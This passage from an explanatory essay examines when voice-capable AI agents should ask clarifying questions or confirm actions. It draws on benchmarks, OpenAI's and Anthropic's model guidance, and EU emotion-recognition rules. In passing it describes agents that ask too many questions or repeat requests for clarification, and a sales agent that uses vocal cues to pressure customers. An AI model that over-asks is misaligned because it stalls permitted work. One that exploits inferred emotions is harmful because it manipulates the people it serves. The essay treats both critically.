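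*When and What to Ask* (2026) turns ordinary question-and-answer collections into conversations where the model must find missing information before it can answer correctly. Training on detailed scoring criteria improved both the models' questions and their final answers.

A test that only rewards questions would give full marks to an agent that asked about everything. *AgentAbstain* avoids this by pairing each case that calls for restraint with a similar one in which the agent should go ahead. *LHAW* (2026), which tests long tasks with information removed, marks agents down for asking the same thing twice or asking for something the task already states. It also flags agents that ask three or more questions without improving their work enough.

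Agents have also asked too many questions in spoken tests. In pilot runs for *Hear2Act*, the audio models often got stuck repeating requests for clarification, so the researchers removed the separate "clarify" action and left only "ask". In the experiment with wrong labels, questions made up 44% to 45% of the text models' turns whether the labels were right or wrong, but the models succeeded more often with the right ones, so the timing of questions seems to matter as much as their number.

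Most of these tests probably overstate how well an agent would catch a lost tone or gesture, because their requests have a visible gap, such as a missing year. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent asks a question when a tool call fails for lack of information, and the framework favours questions that should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. That is sensible, but if an agent takes "You want to delete that one?" as an order, the tool call succeeds and deletes the file without prompting a question.

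### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both want more than literal obedience. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the assistant to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its wording. If the user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not", the assistant should lean towards asking before it does anything with serious consequences. It also must not go beyond what the user asked for. Someone who describes trouble with a colleague may want advice, and the assistant should never message the colleague on its own initiative.

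*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic's models should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, reading it "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several, while someone who asks for a smoother essay probably doesn't want new arguments. It also warns that unhelpfulness is never automatically safe, which is a reason for an agent not to ask about everything.

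OpenAI's rule for handling ambiguity is nearly the same as pC > k. The assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, it should assume they mean Rochester, New York, say so, and let them correct it. It should look for the answer in the context or in available files before asking. Users and developers can override this default.

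The rules on irreversible actions are stricter, and nobody can override them in a conversation. The assistant should prefer steps it can easily reverse, and make backups or do a trial run before taking any others. When a user asks it to delete old promotional e-mails and unsubscribe from unread newsletters, the recommended response is to offer to archive the e-mails instead and to show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing. OpenAI added these principles for agents in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the latest update to the spec came in August 2026, and the summary of changes includes none to these rules.

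Voice gets much less guidance. The 2025 edition distinguishes a voice mode that transcribes the user's speech from one that takes audio directly, but its section on voice is mostly about how the assistant should talk. None of its examples shows a user's tone changing what an instruction means. The closest example is a user who says "See you later, Terry!" to someone else in the room.

The general rules in OpenAI's spec don't fill this gap. Under them, an assistant takes instructions from the plain text of messages and treats images and other non-text data as information without authority unless instructed otherwise, which protects it from commands hidden in a picture. OpenAI can't intend this rule to stop a voice assistant from obeying speech, but the rule leaves open whether a finger pointing on camera is part of the user's instruction, as Grice would say, or merely something in the picture.

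Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules, but they make an exception where errors are so serious that predictability becomes critical. By that reasoning, a developer shouldn't let the model decide whether a bank transfer needs confirmation. The software that executes the transfer can require confirmation every time.

### Reasons not to infer too much from a voice

An agent that listens for doubt, sarcasm or distress will sometimes hear them when they aren't there. If sarcasm is as rare in instructions as it was in the earlier example, most of a sarcasm detector's alarms will be false. The harm depends on what the agent does next. If it asks a question, the user can answer in ten seconds, but if it does the opposite of what the user sincerely said, it could do as much harm as missing a sarcastic remark. *Hear2Act* similarly recommends using vocal evidence to support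 clarification, but not to override what users explicitly say or to decide high-stakes matters without confirmation.

Some users will get more false alarms than others. Speakers from Belfast end ordinary statements with rising pitch, people who stammer pause in the middle of sentences, and Parkinson's disease can flatten a voice until it sounds bored. Listeners from another culture can misjudge a speaker's intentions, and a detector trained mostly on one group may make the same mistake. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 25% of instructions from the tenth of users who speak differently, and 5% from everyone else. The average is 7%, which looks acceptable. But at 40 instructions a day, the first group has to answer ten needless questions, while everyone else answers two. Developers would have to report the error rate for each group to reveal this difference, and they would also have to let users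 turn the feature off.

Giving a model the speaker's voice also reduces privacy, because the model can infer things like the speaker's age and health. He et al. observe that developers of open and closed audio models have begun to pursue different goals in evaluation, so they may disagree about whether a given ability is a skill or a risk. A note on pitch and pauses would protect users' privacy best if software on their own device wrote it and then deleted the recording. The note would keep most of the vocal information that helps an agent identify questions and scope.

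The agent may also use what it hears against the speaker. A helpful assistant that hears a hesitant "okay" would ask what is wrong, but a sales agent could take it as a cue to offer a discount or mention that only two seats are left. If the caller sounds desperate, the agent could choose not to mention a cheaper room. OpenAI's spec rules out manipulation in general terms and forbids the assistant to pursue revenue for OpenAI or other model providers. But a shop's agent works for the shop, and the customer cannot know what it has inferred from their voice.

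### EU rules on emotion recognition

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates such inferences. It defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about their bodies or behaviour. The preamble lists satisfaction as an emotion, but excludes the mere detection of obvious expressions, such as a raised voice or a whisper, unless the system uses them to infer an emotion. Under this definition, the note "pitch rises at the end" may fall outside the rules, while "the user sounds dissatisfied" probably falls inside them. Because the definition also covers intentions, it is unclear whether the rules apply to an agent that uses the rise in pitch to work out what the speaker wants.

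Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a company using emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it and handle their personal data according to EU law. There is an exception for systems that detect or investigate crimes. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 postponed some of the EU AI Act's other deadlines, but COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that it left this date in place. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* says that one system can trigger several transparency duties at once. A call-centre agent that assesses customers' moods might have to disclose both that it is an AI and that it is assessing their moods.

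The rules are much stricter at work and in education, where the Act bans systems that infer people's emotions except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*. An office assistant that listens for frustration in employees' voices could be illegal, while the same product used with customers would need only a notice. Permitted emotion recognition also counts as high-risk, and the requirements for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027.

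### Would confirmation make voice agents useless?

People talk to agents because it is quick and leaves their hands free. If agents answered every instruction with "Are you sure?", many people would go back to pressing buttons. The confirmations could also become worthless. OpenAI warns that asking about trivial actions can teach users to approve everything automatically.

Few instructions need to be confirmed. Suppose someone gives an agent 40 instructions a day, and only two have consequences that are hard to undo. If each confirmation takes ten seconds, confirming all 40 takes nearly seven minutes, and confirming only those two takes 20 seconds. For the other 38, the agent can act, say what it has done and be ready to reverse it.

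Developers can also make more actions reversible. An agent can move a file to the bin instead of erasing it, hold an e-mail for a minute before sending it, or choose a ticket with free cancellation. If undoing a wrong booking takes the user two minutes, the mistake costs $1.20 instead of $500. At a 2% chance of misreading, the average cost is $0.024 per booking, so the agent no longer needs to ask.

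This works only if the user notices the mistake in time. If one wrong booking in ten goes unnoticed until the free cancellation has expired, the average cost of a mistake goes back up to about $51, and the expected cost of acting goes back up to about $1. In that case, the agent should ask, or at least announce the destination, date and price so that the user can't easily miss them.

Whether an action is reversible depends on its consequences as well as on whether the command can be undone. A driver can switch headlights back on in a second, but on a dark road the car may already have hit something. The Chinese carmaker's update protects drivers without asking them anything, by blocking the command to turn off the headlights while the car is moving.

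An agent should act without asking when a delay would be more dangerous than a mistake. If a user says "call an ambulance", the agent should call at once, because a mistaken call is much less serious than a late one. It should also obey "stop" immediately. An agent that halts a task by mistake can usually resume it, but if it is deleting files and asks whether the user really meant "stop", it may finish before it gets an answer.
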